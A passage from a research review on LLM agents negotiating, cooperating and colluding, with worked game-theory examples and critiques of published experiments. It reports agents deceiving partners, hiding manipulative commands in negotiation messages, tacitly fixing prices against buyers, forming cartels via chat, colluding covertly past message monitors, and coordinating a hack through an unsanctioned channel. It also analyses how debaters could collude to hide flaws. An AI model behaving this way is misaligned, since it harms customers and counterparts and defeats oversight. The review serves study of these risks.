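People walked away from more negotiations than the agents did and made simpler deals. They received nearly six promises of troops for each one they gave, while the agents gave more promises than they received.

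The paper gives the share of people's negotiations that ended in a deal as 73.5% in the introduction and the appendix, but as 83.5% in the main results. The lower figure is probably right, because it appears in the detailed table.

The abstract also calls people "significantly less reliable partners" than the agents. The difference is statistically significant for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for the reference agents (65.4% for people against 70.2%, p = 0.43). The abstract of the conference version of *Cooperate to Compete* limits the claim to the best people and the best model.

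### Paying for help

Agents that can make binding payments don't have to rely on a partner's goodwill. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an escape room. One agent has to pull a lever, which lowers its own reward by 1, so that another can leave through a door and gain 10. An agent that maximizes only its own reward won't pull the lever, so neither gains anything, although together they could gain 9.

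The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides the 9 points by contribution. It is the average amount an agent adds to the group's reward over all the orders in which the members could join. In the escape room, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds 9, so each agent's value is

(0 + 9) / 2 = 4.5

The agent at the door therefore gives 5.5 to the agent at the lever. Both end with 4.5 (10 − 5.5 for the first and −1 + 5.5 for the second), which is more than either would get without a deal. The transfer has to be enforceable, because an agent that has already escaped would do better to keep all 10.

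In Shapley-Coop, agents reach such a deal as follows:

1. Each agent announces what it plans to do and considers whether this would help or harm the others.
2. An agent whose plan helps the others asks for payment, and one whose plan harms them offers it. The others accept, refuse or make a counteroffer.
3. After the task, the agents estimate what each of them contributed and negotiate how to divide the reward.

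Calculating a true Shapley value requires knowing what every possible subgroup would have earned, but the formula Hua and colleagues give for the third step uses only what each agent added to the full group. In the escape room, this would credit each agent with 9 points when there are only 9 to divide. A fair result therefore also depends on the negotiation.

In a harder test, four heroes had to defeat a monster within ten turns. Attacking it earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned 0.5. Agents using ordinary negotiation mostly neglected this protective work. The published damage totals imply that they won none of nine games, while teams using Shapley-Coop won eight.

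The method worked less well in a simulated software company. For one program, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25% of the reward, although their contributions, measured by code, decisions, documents and bug fixes, were 5–12% and 31–47% respectively. Agents that argue well for their own importance may be able to distort how the reward is divided.

### Are helpful models poor bargainers?

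Developers train most models to be helpful assistants, which could make them give too much away. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) gives this as a possible reason agents concede early.

In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 got better prices when the other side could make offers but not write messages, and they reached agreement about as often. The messages had apparently led them to accept worse prices. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents correctly worked out what the other side wanted, then often gave it away without getting something they valued in return. They could have done this because they planned poorly as much as because they wished to please.

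In *Cooperate to Compete*, the prompt to bargain harder raised the win rate, but Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted offers most readily, promised the most troops and still won about as often as people did. An agent can be agreeable in conversation and play the rest of the game well. Gemini also deceived others in 31.2% of its conversations, so its agreeable manner was not always sincere.

Larger studies suggest that an accommodating style has benefits as well as drawbacks. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) had 253 people write prompts for agents based on GPT-4o-mini, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer prompts gained less per deal but reached more deals, and in negotiations over several issues they gained more overall. For example, an agent that gains 10 points per deal and reaches a deal in 90% of negotiations would average 9 points per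 negotiation, while a tougher agent that gains 14 points per deal but reaches one in only 60% would average 8.4.

Agents with more dominant prompts got more out of each deal. The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that tricked its opponents into revealing their positions. Its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Employees who had asked for aggressive bargaining did not get significantly better prices once the analysis accounted for their higher asking prices.

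The choice of model mattered more. In parallel versions of the market, Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them, so a person with a weaker agent may not notice that they got a worse deal.

Language models can also lose to programs built for bargaining. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a simulated freight market. The models did significantly worse than the two strongest purpose-built programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. They had 1 to 72 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. One model made almost no deals because its answers took longer than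 the 90-second limit, so agreeableness was not always the problem.

Training can make an agent more or less willing to concede. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), imitating example negotiations made a small model more likely to concede too much, and reinforcement learning then taught it to hold firm while conceding points that mattered little to it. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), imitation instead made models selective, and reinforcement learning made them too eager to close a deal. The reward probably explains part of this, since an agent that gets no reward without a deal has reason to accept a poor one.

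*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training either the buyer or the seller for its own gain made that agent a stronger but less honest bargainer. Training both together left the pair with less value to share.

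## When cooperation between agents becomes collusion

Agents that sell for different owners can gain by not competing. If two airlines' agents both keep fares high, they are cooperating by Deutsch's test, because each does better when the other holds its price. They are also colluding, which means that some agents are cooperating in a way that works against outsiders, in this case ticket buyers, or against the purpose of the system. Alliances in a board game have the same structure, but the rules allow them.

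### One market, two descriptions

Suppose two airlines fly the same route. In convenient units, the price of a seat is 12 minus the total number of seats on offer, and a seat costs nothing to provide. An airline that offers x seats while its rival offers y earns

x · (12 − x − y)

This is highest when x = (12 − y) / 2. If the airlines optimise separately, each offers 4 seats, and neither can gain by changing only its own number. If they act as one company, they do best with 6 seats in total, or 3 each.

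Buyers' surplus is the difference between what the passengers are willing to pay and what they do pay. Here it equals half the square of the number of seats sold.

| | Each optimises alone | Both restrict output |
|---|---|---|
| Seats per airline | 4 | 3 |
| Price | 4 | 6 |
| Earnings per airline | 16 | 18 |
| Buyers' surplus | 32 | 18 |
| Total for everyone | 64 | 54 |

The airlines gain 4 between them and the buyers lose 14. The missing 10 is the value of trips that people no longer take.

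Each airline is tempted to cheat. If its rival offers 3 seats, it earns most by offering 4.5, which brings in 20.25 and leaves the rival with 13.5. In a single round, the arrangement therefore fails. Now suppose that another round follows with probability p, and that after any cheating both airlines go back to 4 seats for good. Restricting output then pays if

18 / (1 − p) > 20.25 + 16p / (1 − p)

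which holds when p is above 9/17, or about 53%. The airlines don't have to exchange a word, since each can see what the other did in the last round.

### Agents that restrict output

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Google's Gemini Pro play a mathematically equivalent game, with 15 in place of 12. Two agents each maximising their own earnings would make 5 units and earn 25 apiece, whereas maximising their combined earnings would mean making 3.75 units and earning about 28 apiece.

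Both agents started with an output of 5. One cut to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the researchers made one agent's opponent raise its output to 5.625, the agent retaliated by going back to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the opponent cut its output sharply. Cooperation also broke down near the end, as the theory of repeated play predicts. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and in the last round an agent produced 5.25, the best reply to 4.5.

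Part of this strategy may have come from the prompt. Yao, Chen and Zhang print the cooperative prompt for a related bidding game, and it tells the agent to aim for low bids on all sides, signal this aim to its opponent, match low bids and punish high ones. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled at the competitive output. Those simply told to maximise profit over all rounds changed their output very slowly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can carry out a collusive strategy than that they will invent one.

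Cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. In groups of more than two, agents that saw only the total output acted erratically and did not reach the cooperative result, although the total is all they need to calculate their own earnings.

Firms can also collude by dividing a market between them; two airlines, for example, might each take one route. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several goods divided the market in this way.

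### High prices without a word

Agents can also set high prices when their prompts contain nothing about cooperation. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it wrote to itself in the previous round. The agents could not message each other.

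Each unit cost 1 to make. Two firms that each maximised their own profit would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. Of five models, only GPT-4 reliably found the best price when it had no competitor, so incompetence is unlikely to explain its high prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both made long-run profit the top priority and instructed the agent to explore different strategies. One added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other mentioned risky or aggressive options and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

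Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. They averaged 1.69 with the prompt about lower prices. The prompt about protecting profits led to substantially higher prices, which brought the firms close to a monopolist's total profit. Agents with either prompt agreed, when asked, that undercutting a competitor sells more, so a difference in knowledge does not explain the difference in prices.

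High prices alone don't prove collusion, so Fish and colleagues looked for signs that agents feared retaliation. They reset finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. With a sentence about undercutting instead, they were 0.038 lower. Both effects are less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, but they were measured over only one round and could grow as the other firm responds. Agents also tended to follow a competitor's price up or down, and did so more strongly with the profit-protecting prompt.

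Fear of a price war probably explains only part of the collusion. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned one. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should have made retaliation less of a deterrent, but the average price barely changed, at 1.685. However, the instruction did not specify how strong the preference should be, so even a perfectly rational agent could have kept colluding.

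The behaviour also appears in a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the profit-protecting prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was about 43% of the way from the competitive profit to the monopoly profit.

The result varies between models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) ran the same experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit-protecting prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but with the other prompt the average price was below it.

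Buyers can collude against a seller too. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. Agents whose prompt pointed out that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the item's value, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of that value. Agents given a prompt about winning more often averaged only 0.6%.

### What a chat channel adds

In an earlier experiment, *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) had two GPT-4 agents act as firms setting prices in a market where the competitive price was 6 and the price that maximised joint profit was 8. Without messages, prices settled near 7 after about 400 rounds. When the agents could talk before each decision, they were discussing prices within 30 rounds, and prices eventually came close to 8. When the researchers cut off communication after 400 rounds, prices settled between 7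 and 8.

Wu and colleagues call this "spontaneous cooperation" and treat it as a sign that the agents were learning from experience. The two firms did cooperate with each other, but their customers paid higher prices as a result. The rules also favoured a collusive ending, because a run stopped once the firms had kept prices high for 200 rounds, so the results could not show a later price war. There were only five runs of each version.

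Newer models have also used communication to fix prices. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents used the available communication channels to collude. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models from every major developer were prompted only to maximise profit in a simulated auction, and they used an optional chat to form cartels. One seller proposed that all of them ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut that price.

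### Warnings, damages and a new seller

Garra tested three ways of lowering prices:

- A warning: the prompt mentions that someone is monitoring the market.
- Expected damages: the simulation subtracts a penalty from a firm's profit. The penalty is the firm's accumulated overcharge multiplied by the chance of detection, which rises with prices. The agents see only the profit that remains.
- A new seller: a third firm enters and picks random prices around the old competitive level.

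The table shows where average prices ended up, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 100 the monopoly price. Garra recalculated both ends of the scale for the market with a third seller.

| Condition | Profit-protecting prompt | Prompt about lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 57 | −17 |
| Warning | 24 | −4 |
| Expected damages | 8 | −9 |
| New seller | −37 | −57 |

With the profit-protecting prompt, six of seven runs still ended above the competitive price after the warning, compared with three under expected damages and none with a new seller. Expected damages reduced high pricing even though the agents' notes showed no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The penalty directly lowers the payoff from high prices, whereas an agent can ignore a warning in its prompt without losing profit.

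Each condition had only seven runs, and the main tests compare the two prompts within each condition, not each remedy with no remedy. The new seller also takes some of the two firms' customers, so it does more than disrupt their arrangement. A regulator can't easily create a real competitor, and calculating damages requires the competitive price, which is known in a simulation but not in a real market.

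### Collusion inside a team

Collusion can also arise among agents that are supposed to share one goal. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, examines an incident in which OpenAI agents, over several days, used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

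*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and later revised) is a set of tests for collusion inside teams of agents. The agents divide up software tasks, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospital departments, exchanging messages before they act. Every combination of actions has a score for the whole team, so the researchers can compare the team's result with the best possible one.

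In the software task, each agent claims one job or none. The team gains points for finished jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points when a job and its worker are poorly matched or when two agents claim the same job.

The tests use four measures:

- Overall regret is the gap between the team's best possible score and its actual score.
- An agent's own regret is the gap between the most it could have earned, given what the others did, and what it earned.
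- Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside a coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.
- The judge score, from 0 to 5, is GPT-5.4's rating of how collusive the messages look, averaged over three sets of instructions.

If two coalition members have regrets of 1 and 3 and the other four agents average 5, the coalition advantage is 5 − 2 = 3. The coalition did better than the other four, but the advantage alone doesn't establish whether it did so at their expense. For example, two agents that privately agree not to claim the same job lower their own regret and also help the team.

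Nakamura and colleagues combine the evidence from messages and actions to separate three kinds of collusion.

| | Actions favour the coalition | Actions do not |
|---|---|---|
| Messages look collusive | Direct collusion | Attempted collusion |
| Messages look innocent | Hidden collusion | None detected |

A monitor that reads only messages would miss hidden collusion, and one that checks only results would miss failed attempts.

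### A private channel for two

In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel in addition to the public one that all agents used. They told the pair to maximise their joint reward in the prompted version, but did not tell them to form a coalition in the unprompted version. The comparison group had only the public channel. The table shows how many of 19 models changed relative to that group.

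| Change | Unprompted | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 (57.9%) | 15 (78.9%) |
| Judge score rose by at least 1 point | 2 (10.5%) | 15 (78.9%) |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude in their main results that unprompted collusion is mostly hidden, because actions changed in more models than messages did. But the two rows use different standards. Any increase in advantage counts, while the judge score has to rise by a full point. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 of 19 models would show an increase about 32% of the time, and at least 15 would about 1% of the time.

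The significance tests in the appendix support a different description of unprompted collusion from the one in the main results. Across the 19 models, the unprompted judge score rose by an average of 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not detect a change in actions. The appendix therefore describes unprompted collusion as mainly attempted, and the evidence supports that description better.

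Even calling this "attempted" collusion may be too strong. On the judge's simplest scale, 1 means very weak hints and 2 means coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point is small. In the paper's example of an unprompted private message, one agent claims a high-priority job that suits it, agrees that its partner should take another, and suggests that they avoid duplicates, as a good colleague might. The judge's ranking of 36 transcripts matched that of three human raters fairly well on the simplest scale (a correlation of 0.67) but less well on the other two (0.37 and 0.42).

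One model did show a change in actions. Nakamura and colleagues extended the test of GPT-4.1-mini from 10 random starting points to 50, and its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because its advantage was already high in the first test, so any luck in that early result carries over into the larger one. They present the finding as exploratory.

The experiment also cannot show that secrecy matters, because the private channel gave two agents both privacy and more room to communicate. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A third version, in which the same two agents get an extra channel that everyone can read, would separate the two effects.

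### Position and persuasion

Agents instructed to collude were more successful when one of them controlled something the others needed. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably got what they wanted. Coalitions made up only of departments often failed because few of their possible actions affected anyone else.

More aggressive instructions did not make collusion more effective. In the software task, a plain instruction to maximise the coalition's reward raised its advantage more than prompts that encouraged deception and manipulation did.

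The researchers also tested three persuasion tactics: passing off bad choices as helpful advice, claiming authority, and offering favours. They call misleading advice the most consistently effective, but in their detailed results it lowered the coalition's regret in five of nine combinations of model and network, the same number as claiming authority. Offering favours did so in three. In the worst cases, claiming authority and offering favours multiplied the coalition's regret by more than 2.6, because the colluders went after the same job.

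False claims spread more easily when several agents repeated them. In the meeting task, when more colluders claimed that a colleague was away all week, more of the other agents believed it. These claims distorted the team's beliefs more than they harmed its overall result.

### Auditing messages and checking claims

Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, a monitor based on the same model as the agents read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public one. With GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, the monitor cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs (p = 0.014).

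This result does not show how the monitor would treat agents without such instructions. Its prompt instructed it to flag private agreements about who would take which job, whether or not they affected anyone else, so it might report the harmless message about avoiding duplicates. Colluders that know about the monitor could also disguise their messages, which this test did not cover.

The second remedy, aimed at false claims, gave all the agents a tamper-proof record of when the colleague in question was really available. The share that believed the lie fell from 8 of 40 to none, although the colluders repeated it about as often as before. This works only for claims that somebody can check against a reliable source. It would expose a lie about an airline's published timetable, but not one about how many seats the airline plans to sell.

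### Can debaters collude?

A debate before a judge fails if the two debaters agree to hide a flaw. The original proposal relies on opposed rewards to prevent this. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, so any deal that helps one debater hurts the other, who then has reason to expose the flaw. The airlines could collude because restricting output raised their joint earnings from 32 to 36, but the debaters' combined reward is zero whoever wins.

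A series of zero-sum debates is still zero-sum, so repetition alone gives debaters no incentive to collude. But it does let two equally good debaters take turns winning and still average zero each in the long run, the same as they would by arguing in earnest. Even a small shared benefit could then make collusion worthwhile.

A simple invented model shows how small. Suppose each debater gains c from every debate in which both keep to the deal, perhaps because training also rewards short debates or because the models share a goal that the developer doesn't know about. Another debate follows each one with probability p. The debater whose turn it is to lose can expect

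c / (1 − p) − 1 / (1 + p)

if both keep taking turns. If it exposes the flaw instead, it wins 1 now and averages zero afterwards, because both then argue in earnest. When p is 0.9, keeping the deal pays if c is above about 0.15. When p is 0.99, it pays if c is above about 0.015. If c is zero, it never pays.

Using two copies of one model could increase the risk of collusion. Copies are more likely to share a hidden goal, which makes c positive. They can also guess each other's moves, which makes it easier to reach a deal without sending messages. The agents in Yao, Chen and Zhang's games estimated an opponent's payoff by assuming the opponent was like themselves, and they stopped cooperating when their payoffs differed greatly.

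None of these experiments tested debaters for collusion. Yao, Chen and Zhang found cooperation in repeated games that were not zero-sum, which fits the reasoning above but does not test it. The closest case is Liao and colleagues' zero-sum version of Deal or No Deal, but the choice of training examples accidentally rewarded agreement, so the rewards were less opposed in practice than the game's design intended.

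Two copies of a model may also overlook the same flaw without any deal. This would look like collusion to the judge, but it is unplanned, like sycophantic agreement, and changing the rewards would not help if neither copy can see the flaw. A debater from another developer might see it, and would also be less likely to share a hidden goal. Erasing the debaters' memories and changing their opponents after each debate would make a deal harder to enforce, but this helps less when every opponent is a copy of the same model, because each copy can expect the next one to behave as it would itself.

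## Testing whether a mode helps

A group of agents may beat a single agent only because it makes more attempts, which can improve accuracy even if the agents never read one another's work. Testing a mode therefore requires two comparisons. The first compares discussion with the same amount of work done without discussion, to find out whether discussion helps. The second compares different modes in otherwise identical discussions. Researchers have made the first comparison far more often than the second.

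### What to hold fixed

A fair test of three agents looking for flights would hold four things fixed:

- The models, because one stronger agent can improve a team in any mode.
- The amount of work, because every round adds calls to the models.
- The information, because an agent that can search the airlines' websites knows more than one that can't.
- The rule for the final answer, because a vote and a judge can pick different itineraries from the same proposals.

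Counting calls understates the cost of a discussion, since agents also have to read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a method for making such comparisons, gives a formula for the number of separate answers that would use as many tokens as a debate. If K agents each answer T times and read the others' latest messages before every answer after the first, the number is

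k = KT + (T − 1) · K · (K − 1) · r

Here r is the share of a separate answer's tokens that the model writes, and the rest are the prompt. If three agents each answer twice and r is 0.5, then k is 6 + 3 = 9, so the fair comparison is with a vote among nine separate answers rather than three.

The token budgets don't have to match exactly. A debate has to beat a vote that uses at least as many tokens to show that it helps. If a vote does as well with no more tokens than the debate, that is enough to show that the debate doesn't help.

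### What a vote does by itself

Suppose each of three agents has a 70% chance of finding the cheapest flight, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least two are right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

A debate that reaches 78.4% accuracy beats the single agent by 8.4 points, but the agents could have done as well by voting on their first answers.

Voting can help even when each agent is usually wrong. If an agent gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a vote among three such independent agents is right 44.8% of the time, with ties broken at random. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that the vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of independent agents grows, if the right answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, adding voters makes the result worse.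 Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so real votes gain less than these calculations suggest.

Sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer is called self-consistency. It is the usual baseline for debate because it needs no communication.

### Early comparisons with voting

Smit and colleagues compared debate with other methods on seven datasets, using GPT-3.5. The table shows each system's best accuracy across its settings, in percent. Medprompt is a non-debate method that combines several answers, each written after the model has read worked examples.

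| Dataset | One agent | Self-consistency | Medprompt | Society of Minds | ChatEval | Multi-Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam) | 60 | 60 | 65 | 64 | 60 | 58 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 75 | 74 | 77 | 74 | 75 | 70 |
| MMLU (medical topics) | 76 | 78 | 74 | 73 | 71 | 72 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 45 | 46 | 48 | 44 | 45 | 46 |
| CIAR (counter-intuitive arithmetic) | 50 | 56 | 54 | 56 | 48 | 52 |
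| GPQA (difficult science) | 33 | 24 | 27 | 27 | 26 | 29 |
| Chess (tracking the pieces) | 27 | 27 | 32 | 26 | 32 | 33 |

The last three columns are debate systems. A debate system came first outright only in chess, by one point. The 24% for self-consistency on GPQA is probably an error, because the same table gives a median of 29%, and a best score can't be lower than the median.

Choosing the best setting on the test questions favours systems whose results vary a lot, so Smit and colleagues also chose each system's settings on other datasets of the same kind. With these settings, every system except Multi-Persona beat a single agent on the medical questions, and self-consistency and Medprompt scored highest. Only Multi-Persona and self-consistency beat a single agent on the other questions. Debate systems were more sensitive to their settings, so a good result on one dataset did not reliably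 predict a good result on another.

In a cleaner comparison, Choi and colleagues had five copies of a model answer each question, then took a vote either immediately or after the copies had debated. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8 | 69.3 |
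| Three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The vote scored higher than debate, even though debate used much more compute. With Qwen, however, the whole difference comes from simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Both methods averaged about 73% on the other six benchmarks. With Llama, the vote still led by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was excluded.

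This is the opposite of what Du and colleagues found in arithmetic, where debate beat voting by nearly 13 points. They used GPT-3.5 and different prompts, so the type of question alone does not determine which method works better.

The lack of improvement fits Choi and colleagues' model, in which agents treat their peers' answers as votes. Suppose an agent starts with the equivalent of six votes for the right answer and four against it, a belief of 60%. If it reads five answers, of which three are right on average, its expected belief becomes (6 + 3) / (10 + 5), still 60%. In the experiments, individual agents' average accuracy also stayed nearly flat from round to round.

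The model ignores the information that an argument adds to an answer. An agent that can check a peer's calculation should give more weight to a correct one, so debate would then favour the right answer. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case by using the answer key to stop agents from changing right answers. On formal logic, this raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%. In a version without the answer key, agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised the average after two rounds to 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

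### Comparisons at equal cost

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for discussion. The team tested 34 configurations, mainly with Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, and estimated the computing time each needed. The table shows the most accurate configuration of each method within about 20 times the computing time of a single answer.

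| Method | Configuration | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | – | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 answers | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4 |

In mixture-of-agents, several copies of a model answer separately, a second layer of copies reads these answers and writes improved ones, and further layers repeat this until a single copy writes the final answer. The method that gained most was thus cooperative, with no copy defending a position.

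Debate answered 13 more questions correctly per 1,000 than self-consistency, and each score has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Because both methods answered the same questions, the margin for the difference could be smaller, but Wunderlich and colleagues do not report it. They recommend self-consistency when the budget is at most three times that of a single answer. For debates with larger budgets, they recommend adding agents before adding rounds.

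Other comparisons mostly find no advantage for debate over a vote that uses similar compute. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which tested 23 small models, three agents debating for three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of four tasks, but the advantage disappeared against a vote of nine separate answers. The vote used no more answers than the debate, and no model had to read another's answer, so by the rule for unequal budgets this is good evidence against a benefit. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting only slightly on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out.

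Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies, including the three above by Smit, Choi and Wunderlich and their colleagues. A multi-agent system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it did not beat a vote or another method that combined several samples. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this proportion does not describe the field as a whole.

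One theory, from *Think More or Read More?* (2026), is that peers' messages take up space an agent could have used for its own reasoning, because a model can handle only so many tokens at once. If an agent has 8,000 tokens and four peers each send it 1,000, it has at most 4,000 left for reasoning. Reading the messages helps only if the agent gains more from them than it would have gained from the reasoning it gives up.

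Debate is most likely to help on difficult questions where agents disagree for different reasons. *SVR-MAD* (2026) tested six copies of GPT-OSS-120B on hard problems, skipping every question on which all six agreed at the start. One form of debate scored 41.8% on olympiad mathematics and 20.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 36.7% and 13.9% for a vote. But debate used about four times as many tokens as the vote on the mathematics problems and eight times as many on Humanity's Last Exam, so a larger vote might have closed the gap.

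Voting works best when agents make different mistakes. If three of five agents make different errors in a sum and reach different wrong answers, two correct answers can be enough to win. But if the agents share a misconception, they will vote for the same wrong answer, and only an argument or new information can correct it.

### When agents know different things

If all agents read the same material, their messages cannot add facts about the question, although the messages may still help an agent reason. To test whether agents can pool facts, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asked five copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate and two of the six that favoured the right one.

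| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5 |
| Vote of five agents, each with part of it | 7.7 |
| Debate among these agents | 18.2 |
| Placebo debate | 24.8 |
| Random choice | 25.0 |

Debate was more accurate than voting by more than ten points, but less accurate than guessing. Voting did badly because the shared criteria led most agents to choose the same wrong candidate. A larger vote of 30 answers was right only 1% of the time. All the agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of the debates.

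As a control, the placebo debate replaced each message with one about a different question, so agents got another attempt and more text to read but no relevant argument. It did better than the real debate, perhaps because irrelevant messages put less pressure on agents to follow the majority. On ordinary MMLU-Pro questions, however, the real debate scored 56.7% and the placebo 55.0%. Bertalanič and Fortuna used the same control and concluded that debate should be compared with controls like this rather than with a single first answer.

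### Logic puzzles

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) examined the debates themselves. They used puzzles in which each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who can do either). The agents had to work out each character's role from what the characters said about themselves and one another.

Each agent first assigned all the roles alone. The team then discussed one character at a time, and each agent could revise its answer for that character before the team moved on. A final vote settled each role. The standard team combined GPT-5 nano with smaller Qwen and Gemini models. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which all the roles were right.

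| Characters | Team vote before | Team vote after | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3 | 69.3 | 35.3 | 77.1 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 46.7 | 27.1 | 55.6 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 36.0 | 22.7 | 44.9 |

These gains are large, but the baseline is weak. Before the debate, the team's vote did worse than its average member, which could happen if one strong agent was often right and the other two outvoted it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from weaker agents adopting the strongest one's answers. A fairer baseline would let the strongest agent work alone with the same number of calls. The protocol also let a stronger model, such as GPT-5, break ties in the final vote.

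Wu and colleagues varied six factors: the number of agents, the mix of models, whether agents saw one another's confidence, the order of discussion, the number of passes through the puzzle, and the puzzle's size. They conclude that the agents' reasoning ability and diversity matter most. In their statistical model, a team that started with ten percentage points more roles correct finished about six points higher, other things being equal. Teams also ended with better answers on puzzles where they initially had no clear majority. Showing confidence, changing the order of discussion and adding a second pass had no clear effect.

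The evidence that agents' ability matters is stronger than the evidence that their diversity does. Mixed teams of strong models did modestly better than three copies of GPT-5 nano, but the other models in those teams may have been better at the puzzles. Wu and colleagues' test of team size has a similar problem, because the fourth agent they added was the strongest. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, mixing Llama with Qwen made the agents' errors less similar but raised the accuracy of their vote by only 0.3 points.

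Stronger agents were also better at resisting a mistaken majority. When most of the team was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 3.6%. Such corrections were rare, but of all the changes, they were the most closely associated with a correct final answer.

### Separating the mode from everything else

The puzzle experiment varied six factors, but not the mode. Motger and colleagues do not count how many of their 141 studies changed only the mode, but their survey gives reasons to expect that few did. A debate involves about a dozen design choices, and researchers often leave some unstated, so published results mix the effects of these choices. Of the 151 debate designs in the survey, 54% gave agents different personas. Agents decided the answer jointly in 52%, and a judge decided it in 39%.

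If a cooperative debate ends in a vote and a competitive one ends with a judge, they differ in both the mode and how the debate is decided. The Adaptive Coopetition experiments had a similar weakness, since the single-mode teams apparently also lost the verifier that picked their partners.

A cleaner test would give both versions of a debate the same first answers, agents, turns and judge, and change only the rule for earning credit. Liao and colleagues came close when they changed the reward in a negotiation game but kept the rules of play the same. However, they measured bargaining rather than the accuracy of answers.

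### Scores for cooperation and competition

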